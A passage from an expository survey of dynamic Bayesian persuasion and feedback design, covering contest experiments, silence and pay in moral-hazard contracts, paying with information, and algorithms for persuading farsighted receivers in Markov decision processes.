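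Marginal cost was proportional to e², so the theory predicts less second-stage effort on average with feedback. Predicted effort is 37 in both stages without feedback, and feedback lowers only the second-stage average, to 35.93. With feedback, predicted second-stage effort is 44 in a tied race and about 27 when the gap is 40. Feedback should raise second-stage effort when the gap is less than about 23 and lower it when the gap is larger.

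The students' behaviour was close to these predictions. Second-stage effort was significantly higher without feedback (p = 0.005), although the theory implies a difference of only about 3 percent. First-stage effort didn't differ significantly between the two treatments (p = 0.109), which is consistent with the cancellation argument. This null result is weaker evidence because the comparison had only eight independent groups and could have missed a modest effect.

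The data fit less well with the prediction that the leader and the laggard would respond equally to the gap. Second-stage effort fell by 0.53 for each unit a student was behind, but by only 0.30 for each unit he was ahead. At a gap of 20, the fitted line gives an effort of about 43 for the leader and 38 for the laggard.

The same asymmetry appears in a more recent experiment without random noise. In Goel, Yan and Zeidel's *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), 180 students in Abu Dhabi bid money for a prize in two stages. Both players in each contest paid their bids, and the higher total won. In theory, a player who is ahead or behind by half the prize's value after the first stage should stop bidding with probability 0.5. In the regression for the full-feedback treatment, players that far behind were about 30 percentage points more likely to stop than players in a tied contest, while players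 that far ahead were no more likely to stop.

Goel and colleagues also compared four feedback policies, which revealed the rival's exact first bid, only who had bid more, only whether the rival's bid had reached a low cutoff, or only whether it had reached a high one. In theory, total bids should equal the value of the prize under all four, because the players compete away any gain. Actual total bids exceeded the prize's value by 7 to 9 percent, with no significant difference between policies. The comparison doesn't test the curvature result, because a bid of 10 costs exactly twice as much as a bid of 5.

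Both experiments guaranteed that feedback was truthful. An employer might not be able to guarantee this, because once the first period is over she wants the workers to believe that the race is close. If she can lie freely, rational workers should ignore her, and their effort should be the same as without feedback. Ederer points out that if she can stay silent but can't lie, she will end up revealing everything. She would always announce a close race, so the workers would take silence to mean a large gap. She would then prefer to announce any gap smaller than the one they assumed. An employer whose workers have convex marginal costs therefore has to commit to silence to benefit from it. Aoyagi argues that silence is the easiest policy to enforce, since any report is an obvious breach.

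In a third treatment, Ederer and Fehr let participants playing employers send each worker a private, possibly false message about the gap. Workers responded to these messages, although in theory they should have ignored them. They had some reason to respond, because the messages were informative even though the true gap was on average about twice the reported one. Workers allowed for this understatement by choosing less effort at any given reported gap than when reports were truthful.

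Effort also declined over the rounds. In the last three rounds, first-stage effort was almost 25 percent lower than in the other two treatments. Workers who had received more reports of suspiciously small gaps reduced their effort more, by about one unit in each stage for every such report. Ederer and Fehr explain the second-stage responses by assuming that some employers dislike lying, so it makes sense for workers to give messages some weight. That assumption can't explain why workers put in less effort before receiving any message. They suggest this happened because people resent being lied to and reduce their effort when they expect it.

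## Combining feedback with pay

The employer in Ederer's contests takes the prize as given and decides only what to tell the workers. Many employers also decide what to pay. Money gives a sender another way to reward a receiver, but she still has reason to care what he knows because it affects how much she has to pay him.

*Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2025) studies a sender who chooses both feedback and pay for a single worker. The main example is an associate at a professional partnership, such as a law firm, where the partners find out before he does whether he is good enough to join them. At each moment he secretly works or idles. Work costs him c per year and is worth 1 per year to the sender, with c below 1. She can observe only a success, such as proof that he has the skills of a partner. The success happens at most once, depends on how much he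 has worked in total, and is invisible to him.

She commits in advance to a reward for each date on which he might succeed and to a policy for telling him about his success. She pays the reward only at the end, so that the payment doesn't reveal the success. He has no money, so she can't fine him. Neither of them discounts the future.

### What silence buys and what it costs

Once the worker learns that he has succeeded, he stops, because he can't succeed a second time and nothing he does afterwards changes his reward. The sender would like him to continue, since his work is worth more than the effort it takes, and she can keep him working by not telling him that he has succeeded.

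A worker who isn't told whether he has succeeded costs more to motivate, because he knows his effort is wasted if he already has. Let F(t) be the probability that a worker who never idles has succeeded by time t, and f(t) its density. A worker who knows he hasn't succeeded yet expects success at the rate λ(t) = f(t)/(1 − F(t)), so a reward of c/λ(t) just covers his cost of effort, c. An uninformed worker expects success only at the rate f(t), so he needs c/f(t). If success comes at a constant rate of one per year of work and c is 0.25, the informed worker always needs a reward of 0.25. After a year of silence, the uninformed worker thinks it 63 percent likely that he has already succeeded, so he needs 0.68.

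The sender can't just raise the reward as the receiver becomes less hopeful. Success arrives when his total effort reaches some hidden amount, so idling for a month only delays it by a month. If the reward is rising, he gains by waiting. To stop him, she has to raise the earlier rewards as well, which Ely and colleagues call the "backward compounding effect". With three years of silence, she has to offer the final reward of c/f(3), about 5.02, from the first day. Her expected wage bill is then 4.77 for work worth 3.

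This problem arises only because the worker can pause secretly. If he could never restart after stopping, the principal could stay silent for all three years and let the reward rise along c/f(t). The worker would just cover his costs, and the principal would keep the whole surplus of 2.25.

### Silence first, then full disclosure

The best policy has at most two phases. The sender says nothing until a date t\*. From then until a final date T, she tells the worker about his success as soon as it happens, or at t\* if he has already succeeded. A success after t\* earns him c/λ(T), and a success during the silent phase earns him an extra cF(t\*)/f(t\*).

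To find the best t\*, suppose she stays silent until s. If she extends the silence slightly, she gains F(s) per unit of time, because that is the probability that he has already succeeded and would otherwise stop. Her expected spending on the extra reward is cF(s)²/f(s), and this rises at the rate

F(s)[2c + cΦ(s)], where Φ(s) = F(s) × d(1/f(s))/ds.

One c arises because more successes now fall in the silent phase and earn the extra reward. The other arises because the extra reward itself has to grow as he becomes surer that he has already succeeded. The term cΦ(s) reflects the falling chance of success, which pushes the reward up further. She therefore extends the silence until

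1 − 2c − cΦ(t\*) = 0.

Φ is zero at the start, so silence is worthwhile only if c is below 1/2. With a constant success rate, the formula gives t\* = ln((1 − c)/c)/λ, which is 1.10 years in the example.

This calculation compares only policies with an initial silence. To cover all the others, Ely and colleagues let p(t) be the probability that the worker is still working at t and show that the sender's payoff is

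∫ p(t)[1 − 2c − cΦ(t)] dt + cT.

p(t) can't exceed 1, and it never falls below 1 − F(t) because she has no reason to dismiss an unsuccessful worker before T. By assumption, Φ never falls, so once the term in brackets turns negative, it stays negative. She therefore wants p(t) as high as possible until t\* and as low as possible afterwards. A constant delay like the one in Ely's email problem is worse here because it keeps the worker partly uninformed late in the relationship, when this is most expensive.

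The next table shows what the order is worth over three years.

| Policy | Expected years of work | Expected pay | Sender's payoff | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate disclosure throughout | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Silence throughout | 3.00 | 4.77 | −1.77 | 4.02 |
| Silence for 1.10 years, then immediate disclosure | 1.38 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Immediate disclosure for 1.90 years, then silence | 1.01 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

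The last two policies have equally long silences and leave the worker the same payoff, 0.23. When the silence comes first, two in three workers succeed during it and keep working anyway. When it comes last, only 15 percent of workers remain when it begins. The sender must still leave every worker 0.23, because any of them could idle until the silence began and then earn that much.

### When to give up on the worker

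If the success rate is constant, the sender keeps an unsuccessful worker for as long as she can. During the second phase she pays him only enough to cover his costs, and she gains 1 − c from each year he works.

She may give up earlier if a lack of success is bad news about his ability. Suppose that only half of all workers are able, that able workers succeed at a rate of one per year, and that the others never do. The silent phase still lasts 1.10 years, but the success rate of those who haven't succeeded now falls towards zero. To keep them working until T, she has to offer c/λ(T) for a late success, and backward compounding adds any increase to the earlier rewards too. By Ely and colleagues' equations, extending T is worthwhile only while

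(1 − F(T))[1 − 2c − cΦ(T)] + c > 0.

In the example, she dismisses workers who haven't succeeded after 1.54 years. At that point, such a worker has an 18 percent chance of being able, and the reward for a late success has reached 1.41. If nine workers in ten are able, she waits 2.02 years. In both cases she dismisses people whose work is still worth four times what it costs them, because keeping them would raise everyone's pay.

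The two phases remain under several changes to the model. If success is valuable in itself, the sender extends the second phase and keeps the silent phase the same. If the worker sometimes learns of his success without the sender's help, the silent phase is just as long and its reward is lower, but the sender is worse off because the worker stops early more often.

Real firms do some of this. Ely and colleagues cite David Maister's 1993 book on professional partnerships, which reports that partners often withhold performance information from associates to prolong their trial period. Maister advised against it because it can discourage the strongest associates. The model also predicts a cluster of promotions when the silent phase ends, with larger prizes for people who succeed earlier. Studies of some large firms have found that faster promotion goes with larger rewards, but other theories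 predict this too. Testing this pattern together with the timing of feedback would distinguish the model from those theories, but nobody seems to have done so.

### Paying only when information runs out

The sender in Luo's model can see what the receiver does, and she loses nothing by delaying payment until she has committed to reveal the state in every later period. Information costs her nothing to produce, but it can be a very poor reward for her to give, because a well-informed receiver may do things that hurt her badly and help him only a little. The result depends on her being able to combine information with money.

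Suppose a ride-hailing company wants a driver to accept every ride, but each ride is good for him only with probability 0.3. He gets 1 if he accepts a good ride or refuses a bad one, and 0 otherwise. This is the prosecutor's problem again. Under the one-off disclosure that is best for the company, he accepts 60 percent of rides, half of them bad, and his expected payoff is 0.7 per ride.

Suppose the company owes him 0.3 tomorrow for something he does today. It costs the company k to give him a payoff of 1 in cash, so it can settle the debt for 0.3k. It could instead tell him everything tomorrow, which also raises his payoff by 0.3. He would then refuse the 30 percent of rides that are bad but that he would otherwise accept. If a ride is worth less than k to the company, losing these rides costs less than paying him. If a ride is worth more than k, the company can tell him the truth and still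 get him to accept each of these bad rides by giving him a payoff of 1 in cash. This costs 0.3k, the same as using cash alone.

Combining information with payment never costs the sender more than payment alone. Whenever she plans to pay the receiver while she is still withholding information, she can instead promise to disclose more later, adding later payments where needed. By repeating this step, she can postpone payment until she has no more disclosure to promise. The disclosure has to come later because the receiver gets today's information before he acts and would keep it even if he refused to do what she wants.

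The saving can be large if the company loses little by sharing some of its information. Suppose the driver gets an airport ride worth 2 to the company and a suburban ride worth 0.5 every day, and k is 1. The company wants him to accept every airport ride, which gives him 0.3 a day on those rides instead of the 0.7 he could get by refusing them all. It therefore owes him 0.4 a day. If both sides are very patient, it can cover 0.3 of this by telling him which suburban rides are good, which loses it 0.15 in refused rides, and pay the remaining 0.1 in cash. Its average payoff is 2.05 a day, compared with 1.90 if it paid the whole 0.4 in cash.

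Luo shows that using information before money is always optimal, but other orders are sometimes just as good. If the company offered only airport rides, revealing the truth would cost it exactly as much as cash, so it could use either first. When states are drawn afresh each period, he proves that every optimal contract uses information before money if and only if two conditions hold. At the margin, rewarding the receiver with information must reduce the sender's payoff by less than an equally valuable payment would, and every optimal contract must at some point require an action that the receiver wouldn't choose for himself. The second condition holds whenever payments would help the sender even in a one-off meeting. Both conditions hold when the company also has suburban rides to reveal.

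The contract also allows payments only from the sender to the receiver. If the driver could pay the company, the company could sell him full information at the start and then pay him to take whichever rides it wanted.

Luo suggests that this logic may explain Uber's loyalty programme, which gives drivers in higher tiers more information about rides. In his model, the company counts how often a driver takes rides he would rather refuse and eventually promotes him to a tier where it reveals the state. The resemblance is only weak evidence for this explanation, since a company might give its most active drivers better information just to keep them.

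The sender must be able to tie payment to what the receiver does. In Liu's model of unknown rewards, where wages can't depend on effort or completion, the sender's best policy is to make all her payments at the start if she is at least as patient as the worker.

### A founder with no cash

Some employers can't pay until there is something to sell. Kaya (2023), in *Paying with information*, studies a founder who can offer an employee only a fixed share of future income. Neither knows whether the founder's project is good. The founder can test it only on what the employee has just built, so each test requires the employee to work. The founder can commit to the current test but not to later ones, and both see the results.

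Suppose development takes a year and the project is good with probability 0.3. A finished bad project earns 1.1 however hard the employee works, and a good one earns up to 2.4 if he works all year. He could earn 1 elsewhere, and working instead of idling costs him another 0.5 over the year. So if the project is bad, it is best for him to stay but do no work.

The founder can offer him a share of 62.5 percent, which just covers his costs of 1.5 if the project is good. He will then start only if she fully tests the project at once, and he leaves if it is bad. Her expected payoff is 0.3 × 0.375 × 2.4 = 0.27.

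She can instead offer 80 percent and let him learn slowly. With that share, after 0.12 of a year, or about six weeks, he would rather finish even a bad project than leave. At six weeks, finishing would get him 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, the same as he would get elsewhere in the remaining time. Kaya calls him "vested" from that point.

Until he is vested, the founder designs tests that sometimes reveal that the project is good but never that it is bad. Good news comes just often enough to keep him working. Once he is vested, she reveals whether the project is good, and if it is bad, he stays but stops working. He gains 0.42 on a good project and loses 0.18 on a bad one, so his expected payoff is zero. Her payoff rises to about 0.30.

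Gradual learning saves bad projects that are worth finishing, but it also leads to six weeks of useless work on them. For each bad project, the gain from finishing it is 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 and the loss from wasted effort is 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06. (This ignores a small direct benefit that the founder gets from effort in the model.) Kaya proves that one of these two contracts is always best, and that gradual learning is better when the gain exceeds the loss. If the chance of a good project were 0.7, a share of about 69 percent would be enough to attract him to gradual learning. But with the smaller share he would take almost three months to vest, and the loss from wasted effort would rise to about 0.12. This is more than the gain of 0.1, so the founder would choose immediate learning.

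She can't avoid the waste by offering an even larger share, because he would then be willing to work longer for each piece of news, and she would make him do so since she can't commit to future tests. If she had cash, she could pay him about 0.58 for staying and add a 38 percent share. He would then stay whether the project was good or bad but work only if it was good, so she could reveal everything at once and get 0.34. She could also avoid the delay if she could change his share after the test at no cost. Slow learning in Kaya's result therefore depends on scarce cash and rigid contracts. It also requires that keeping the employee be expensive compared with making him work. When making him work is more expensive, any share large enough to do so also makes him stay, and gradual learning disappears.

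### Why the order differs

The best time to disclose varies across the three models mainly because they differ in whether the sender can still pay the receiver to take the action she wants once the receiver knows the truth.

If the driver learns that a ride is bad, Luo's company can see whether he takes it and pay him if he does. The company therefore loses little by rewarding him with information first and money last.

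The law firm can't pay an associate to keep working after he learns that he has succeeded, because nothing measures his further effort. Luo notes that his argument may fail for this reason when the sender can't see the receiver's actions. The firm therefore gives no feedback at first and promises money throughout, with the largest rewards for early success.

Ely and colleagues' last extension supports this explanation. In it, the worker can succeed any number of times, and the sender can watch for successes at a cost of m per year. If watching is free, she can tell him everything and pay c/λ for each success. He then never stops, and she keeps the whole surplus. If m is greater than c, it again helps her to stay silent some of the time. With m = 0.5 and the earlier numbers, she gets 0.75 over three years by watching constantly and telling him everything. She gets about 0.85 if she instead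 divides the time into six half-year periods, watches in each one only until the first success, and tells him the result at the end of the period.

Kaya's model falls in between. The founder has already fixed the employee's share, so she can't pay him extra to stay after bad news. She hides such news until the share alone is enough to keep him. The share therefore determines how long she can delay disclosure, whereas in Luo's model disclosure postpones payment.

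### Using a midterm result that both sides see

A sender who has to share an interim result can still choose its consequences. Cetemen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Midterm Review*, study an employer who can't pay more than a fixed maximum, as in many public-sector jobs. The worker's effort is hidden, output is noisy, and both sides see the score at a single review. The best contract sorts all possible scores into at most four groups:

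| Review score | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Very low | The worker leaves with nothing |
| Fairly low | He continues and gets the maximum payment only if he meets a hard final target |
| Fairly high | He continues with an easier final target |
| Very high | He gets the maximum payment at once and does no more work |

The employer has to leave the worker some surplus anyway to make him work after the review. Giving him more of it after a good score also rewards his earlier effort. She ends the job after a very good score because she has reached the limit on pay, and time off is the only reward she can add.

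If the employer could pay enough, she would do better to skip the review and offer a very large prize for an exceptional final result. In one of Cetemen and colleagues' examples, the pay limit is 2, barely above the 1.96 needed to motivate the worker without a review. The best review comes about 73 percent of the way through the job and raises her payoff from 0.195 to 0.239. With a limit of 5, a review at any date makes her worse off.

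Choosing when to hold the review involves a trade-off similar to Ball's. A later review measures past effort more accurately, but it leaves less future work, and the employer rewards effort through the terms of that work. A very early review is always a mistake in this model, because the score is almost pure noise. Short probation periods must therefore serve some other purpose, such as finding out whether a new worker suits the job.

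## Computing disclosure plans for long decision problems

The models so far are simple enough to solve by hand. A navigation app faces a harder problem because it advises a driver at every junction, and each turn determines which roads he can take next. Computer scientists have studied how to compute a sender's policy for problems like this.

They model the receiver's problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of situations, the actions available in each, the payoffs, and the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. Those probabilities depend on the current situation and action, but not on how the receiver got there. Computer scientists call the situations "states", but here "state" still means the hidden fact. Both players see the current situation, but only the sender sees the hidden state, which is new at each step. Since each state is new, today's disclosure doesn't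 make tomorrow's less valuable, whereas it does in Ball's model.

*Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three situations: a start, a middle and a goal. At the start, the receiver can opt out, which gives the sender nothing, or choose between two actions that both lead to the middle. Each action is equally likely to be the right one. The right action gives each player 1, while the wrong one gives the receiver −1 and the sender nothing. From the middle, the receiver can go on to the goal, as the sender wants, or return to the start. Each step of delay halves the value of a payoff.

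Without information, the receiver opts out. If the sender always tells him which action is right, a myopic receiver goes to the middle and then to the goal. Her payoff is 6, of which 1 comes from the first step. A forward-looking receiver keeps returning to the start, because he earns another 1 each time by following her advice. She then gets only 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3.

She can get the full 6 by telling him the truth at the start and threatening to stop advising him if he turns back. She could also make returning less attractive by giving worse advice. If she names the right action only 55 percent of the time, he goes on to the goal, but she gets only 0.55 + 5 = 5.55.

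### When the threat of silence is enough

Gan and colleagues show how to compute a policy with this threat for any problem of this kind. They first calculate what the receiver could earn from each situation if he never got any more information. From this they determine which recommendations he would accept if he expected no more information. They then use linear programming to find the best of these recommendations for the sender, taking into account where each action leads. Finally, they add the threat that the sender will permanently stop giving information if the receiver ever disobeys. A forward-looking receiver obeys because he would accept each recommendation even without expecting more information, and obeying lets him keep receiving it.

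The threat is therefore enough when the sender's only difficulty is that future information gives the receiver a reason to act against the sender's interests. But under this policy the receiver never has to accept a loss today to get information tomorrow, so the policy makes no use of the rewarding effect.

In simulations on randomly generated problems, the policy earned the sender almost as much as controlling the receiver's actions directly, when their interests weren't opposed. These problems are an easy test, though. As Gan and colleagues note, all actions in them lead to equally good futures on average, so the sender rarely needs the receiver to make a sacrifice.

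The threat also depends on the sender being able to announce her policy first. In *Information Bargaining*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that this ability gives her most of her leverage, and that a receiver with a similar power to commit would bargain over the policy.

### Why the sender has to remember the past

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs*, construct a small example in which the sender does need a sacrifice. In their interpretation, a ride-hailing platform wants drivers at a distant airport. Half the time, the driver gets a passenger who is going there and earns 10 on the way. Otherwise he chooses between driving there empty, which costs him 10, and staying away, which gives both sides nothing.

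At the airport, the platform offers him an order that is equally likely to be good or bad for him, and only the platform knows which. The following payoffs are from the paper, with the orders added to make them concrete.

| Order | Driver's payoff if he accepts | Platform's payoff if he accepts | Driver's payoff if he declines | Platform's payoff if he declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good for him | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
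| Bad for him | −20 | 100 | 0 | 20 |

A driver who knows nothing about the order expects 0 whether he accepts or declines, so he is willing to accept every order, which gives the platform 50 on average. If the platform tells him whether the order is good, he accepts only good orders. The platform and the driver then each expect 10, which is just enough to make the empty trip worthwhile for the driver.

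| Policy at the airport | Platform's payoff if he had a passenger | Platform's payoff if he didn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend every order to everyone | 50 | 0 (he stays away) | 25 |
| Tell everyone the truth | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tell the truth only to drivers who came empty | 50 | 10 | 30 |

The last policy is the best, but the platform can use it only if it remembers how the driver arrived. A history-free rule depends only on the present situation and the hidden state, so it has to treat both drivers alike. The platform then can't reward one driver for his trip without giving the same information to the other, who hasn't earned it, so it can earn at most 25. It also earns only 25 with Gan and colleagues' threat, because a driver who expected no help at the airport would never go there empty.

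### Why history-free rules are hard to compute

A sender who uses the whole history has far more policies to choose from than one who ignores it, but her problem is easier to compute. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Gan and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for a myopic receiver. For a forward-looking receiver, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a nearly optimal history-free rule unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

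If the hidden state is uncertain in λ situations, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee 1/√λ of the best history-free payoff, let alone a fixed percentage. This is true even with only two possible hidden states, and also if the sender can remember a fixed number of recent steps.

Bernasconi and colleagues prove a related result for problems with a limited number of steps. Their construction, which shows where the difficulty comes from, uses a network of towns joined by roads. Half the time, the receiver first either takes a payoff of 1 and stops, or does the sender a favour worth 1 to her. If he does the favour, he is put on a random road and drives to one of the two towns it joins. The other half of the time, he arrives in a random town. In each town he can guess a coin toss, which pays him 1 if he is right, or play safe, which gives each player 1/2.

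The receiver will do the favour only if he expects to learn the result of a coin toss afterwards. Under a history-free rule, every road must therefore lead to at least one town where the sender reveals the result. But she loses 1/2 whenever a receiver reaches one of these towns without having done her a favour. So she wants the smallest set of towns that touches every road, but finding even a nearly smallest set is a well-known hard problem.

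With three towns in a line, she would choose the middle one and get 2/3. If she can remember which receivers did her the favour, she can reveal the coin toss in any town, but only to them. She then has no network problem to solve and gets 3/4.

### Storing a promise instead of a history

Remembering the full history isn't practical either. With 10 situations, 3 actions and 20 steps, the receiver could reach the last step by about 10²⁹ different histories. Bernasconi and colleagues replace the history with a single number, the promised value, which Zhao and colleagues used for a state that never changes. Because a new hidden state is drawn at each step, the sender doesn't have to track the receiver's beliefs as well.

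In a promise-form scheme, the sender's recommendation depends on the situation, the hidden state and the current promise, which is the least the receiver should expect from now on. An update rule sets the next promise based on the current promise, the situation, the recommended action and the situation that follows. The sender can recover the current promise by starting from a promise of zero and applying this rule to each past step in turn. The airport policy needs only two promises.

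| Where the driver is | Current promise | Recommendation | Next promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the way with a passenger | 0 | None needed | 0 |
| Without a passenger | 0 | Drive to the airport | 10 |
| At the airport | 0 | Accept every order | None |
| At the airport | 10 | Accept only good orders | None |

At each step, the scheme has to satisfy the two conditions from Zhao and colleagues' model, promise-keeping (which Bernasconi and colleagues call honesty) and obedience.

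A driver promised 10 at the airport gets a good order half the time and earns 20 from it, so he earns the promised 10 on average. Driving there without a passenger gives him −10 + 10 = 0, the same as staying away. Each test requires looking only one step ahead. If the scheme passes both tests everywhere, the receiver obeys throughout, and there is no need to check his incentives after every possible history.

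The sender needs to track only the current step, the current situation and the receiver's expected payoff. Suppose that, under her best history-dependent policy, several histories match on all three. She can pick the history after which she does best and use its continuation after all of them. The receiver's earlier incentives don't change, because they depended only on the payoff he expected, and she does at least as well as before.

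### Running time and approximation

Bernasconi and colleagues compute the scheme by working backwards from the last step. For each situation and each possible promise, the algorithm finds the recommendations and promises for the next step that give the sender the highest payoff while passing both tests. It stores that payoff in a table, which it uses to solve the step before. If no policy can keep a promise, the algorithm marks that promise as impossible.

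A promise could be any number, so the algorithm considers only multiples of a small amount δ. Choosing recommendations and the next promises together is still difficult on this grid, so the algorithm first lets the sender promise a lottery over future values, then replaces each lottery with its average, rounded down to the grid. Averaging doesn't hurt the sender because her best payoff is concave in what she promises, and rounding down doesn't hurt her because it lets her promise slightly less.

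With H steps and δ = ε/(2H), the sender gets at least as much as under the best exact policy, but the receiver may lose up to ε by obeying. The running time is polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the problem. In the example with 10²⁹ histories, if payoffs at each step lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.1, the algorithm considers about 8,000 promises and fills in about 1.6 million table entries. Halving ε doubles both numbers.

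In the published version of their paper, Bernasconi and colleagues assume that the receiver obeys despite this small loss. The assumption matters when he is exactly indifferent. If the platform gave drivers who came empty an expected payoff of 9.9 instead of 10, a driver who maximised exactly would stay away, and the platform's payoff would fall from 30 to 25. The platform couldn't add a safety margin, because information at the airport can be worth at most 10 to him.

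The algorithm in *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (2023) tracks every pair of payoffs the sender and receiver could still get, rather than the sender's best payoff for each promise. The set of possible pairs also depends only on the most recent situation and action, so the algorithm doesn't need the full history. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) extends promise-form policies to a sender who influences the receiver with payments. There too, history-free policies are worse for the sender and harder to compute.

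### The same choice in every period

If the receiver faces the same situation in every period, the sender's problem is much simpler. Li and Lin use this case to compute the dynamic benchmark, their term for the most a sender could earn over T periods if she knew the receiver's beliefs. Because his actions don't change his situation and a new state is drawn each period, her recommendations can depend on the date alone until he disobeys.

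Let F(t, g) be the most she can earn from period t onwards if the receiver must expect at least g more than he would get without information. In each period she chooses a signal and the surplus g′ that she promises for the periods after it, to maximise

(her payoff today) + F(t + 1, g′).

The receiver's surplus today plus γg′ must be at least g, where γ is his discount factor. After each recommendation, γg′ must also be at least as large as what he could gain today by disobeying it. The benchmark is F(1, 0).

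The table shows the recursion applied to their example with three actions and three states, for two periods and γ = 1. The first row is the static persuasion policy.

| Surplus promised for period 2 (g′) | Her best payoff in period 1 | Her best payoff in period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.875 | 0.60 | 1.475 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.55 |
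| 0.5 (full disclosure) | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.35 |

Up to 0.3, each extra 0.1 of promised surplus lowers the sender's second-period payoff by 0.05 and raises her first-period payoff by more than that. At 0.3 the receiver already takes the sender's favourite action every time, so the sender gains nothing more from a larger promise.

With more periods and an impatient receiver, the sender's best policy alternates between asking him for sacrifices and compensating him for them. She can't delay compensation for long, because the amount he needs grows by a factor of 1/γ each period. If γ is 0.7 and he gives up 0.1 today, she can compensate him with 0.14 in the next period, but after five periods he would need 0.59, which is more than the surplus of 0.5 that even full disclosure gives him in one period.

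As the receiver becomes fully patient and the relationship very long, the sender's average payoff approaches the most she could get from any policy that leaves him no worse off on average than if she disclosed nothing. In the example, this limit is 0.85. She tells him the truth in the first two states and recommends her favourite action in the third, and he gets 0.5, the same as without information.

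### When the sender has to learn what the receiver believes

To compute these policies, the sender has to know how likely the receiver thinks each state is. If she doesn't, Li and Lin show how she can learn it from his actions. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and he wants to match his action to the state. She sends a signal that is twice as likely in A as in B. If he responds with the action for A, his initial belief in A must be at least 1/3. She can then choose another signal to test whether it is at least 2/3. Each test can halve the remaining range, so she quickly gets close to his true belief.

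A forward-looking receiver may give misleading responses to get better information later. Li and Lin limit this by delaying the effect of each response. The sender records the receiver's first response to the test signal, then keeps the same policy for another m periods and ignores his actions during them. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, he can gain at most γ^(m+1)/(1 − γ) by misleading her. With γ = 0.9, this is about 0.05 after a delay of 50 periods and 0.0002 after 100. He may still mislead her when he is almost indifferent between two actions, but this causes only a small error in her estimate.

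Even a small estimation error can ruin a policy that leaves the receiver indifferent between obeying and disobeying. Once the sender has her estimate, she therefore has to adjust the policy to make him prefer obeying by some margin. Li and Lin do this by mixing in some full disclosure, which strengthens both the guidance he gets now and the reward he expects later. Making each recommendation more convincing isn't enough, because it could also make future information less valuable to him and so weaken his reason to obey today.

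The sender's total loss, compared with the dynamic benchmark, provably grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of T, the number of periods. Going from a thousand periods to a million multiplies this bound by four, so the bound on her average loss per period falls by a factor of 250. Over a long enough horizon, she does almost as well per period as if she had known the receiver's belief from the start.

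To reward the receiver, the sender has to make what she tells him soon depend on what he does now. But to learn his beliefs from his actions, she has to wait a while before letting those actions affect what she tells him, so that he has little reason to mislead her. A more patient receiver never hurts a sender who knows his beliefs, but he has more to gain from misleading one who doesn't, so she has to wait longer between tests. Li and Lin prove that if he doesn't discount the future at all, no learning algorithm can keep her loss from growing in proportion to the number of periods.
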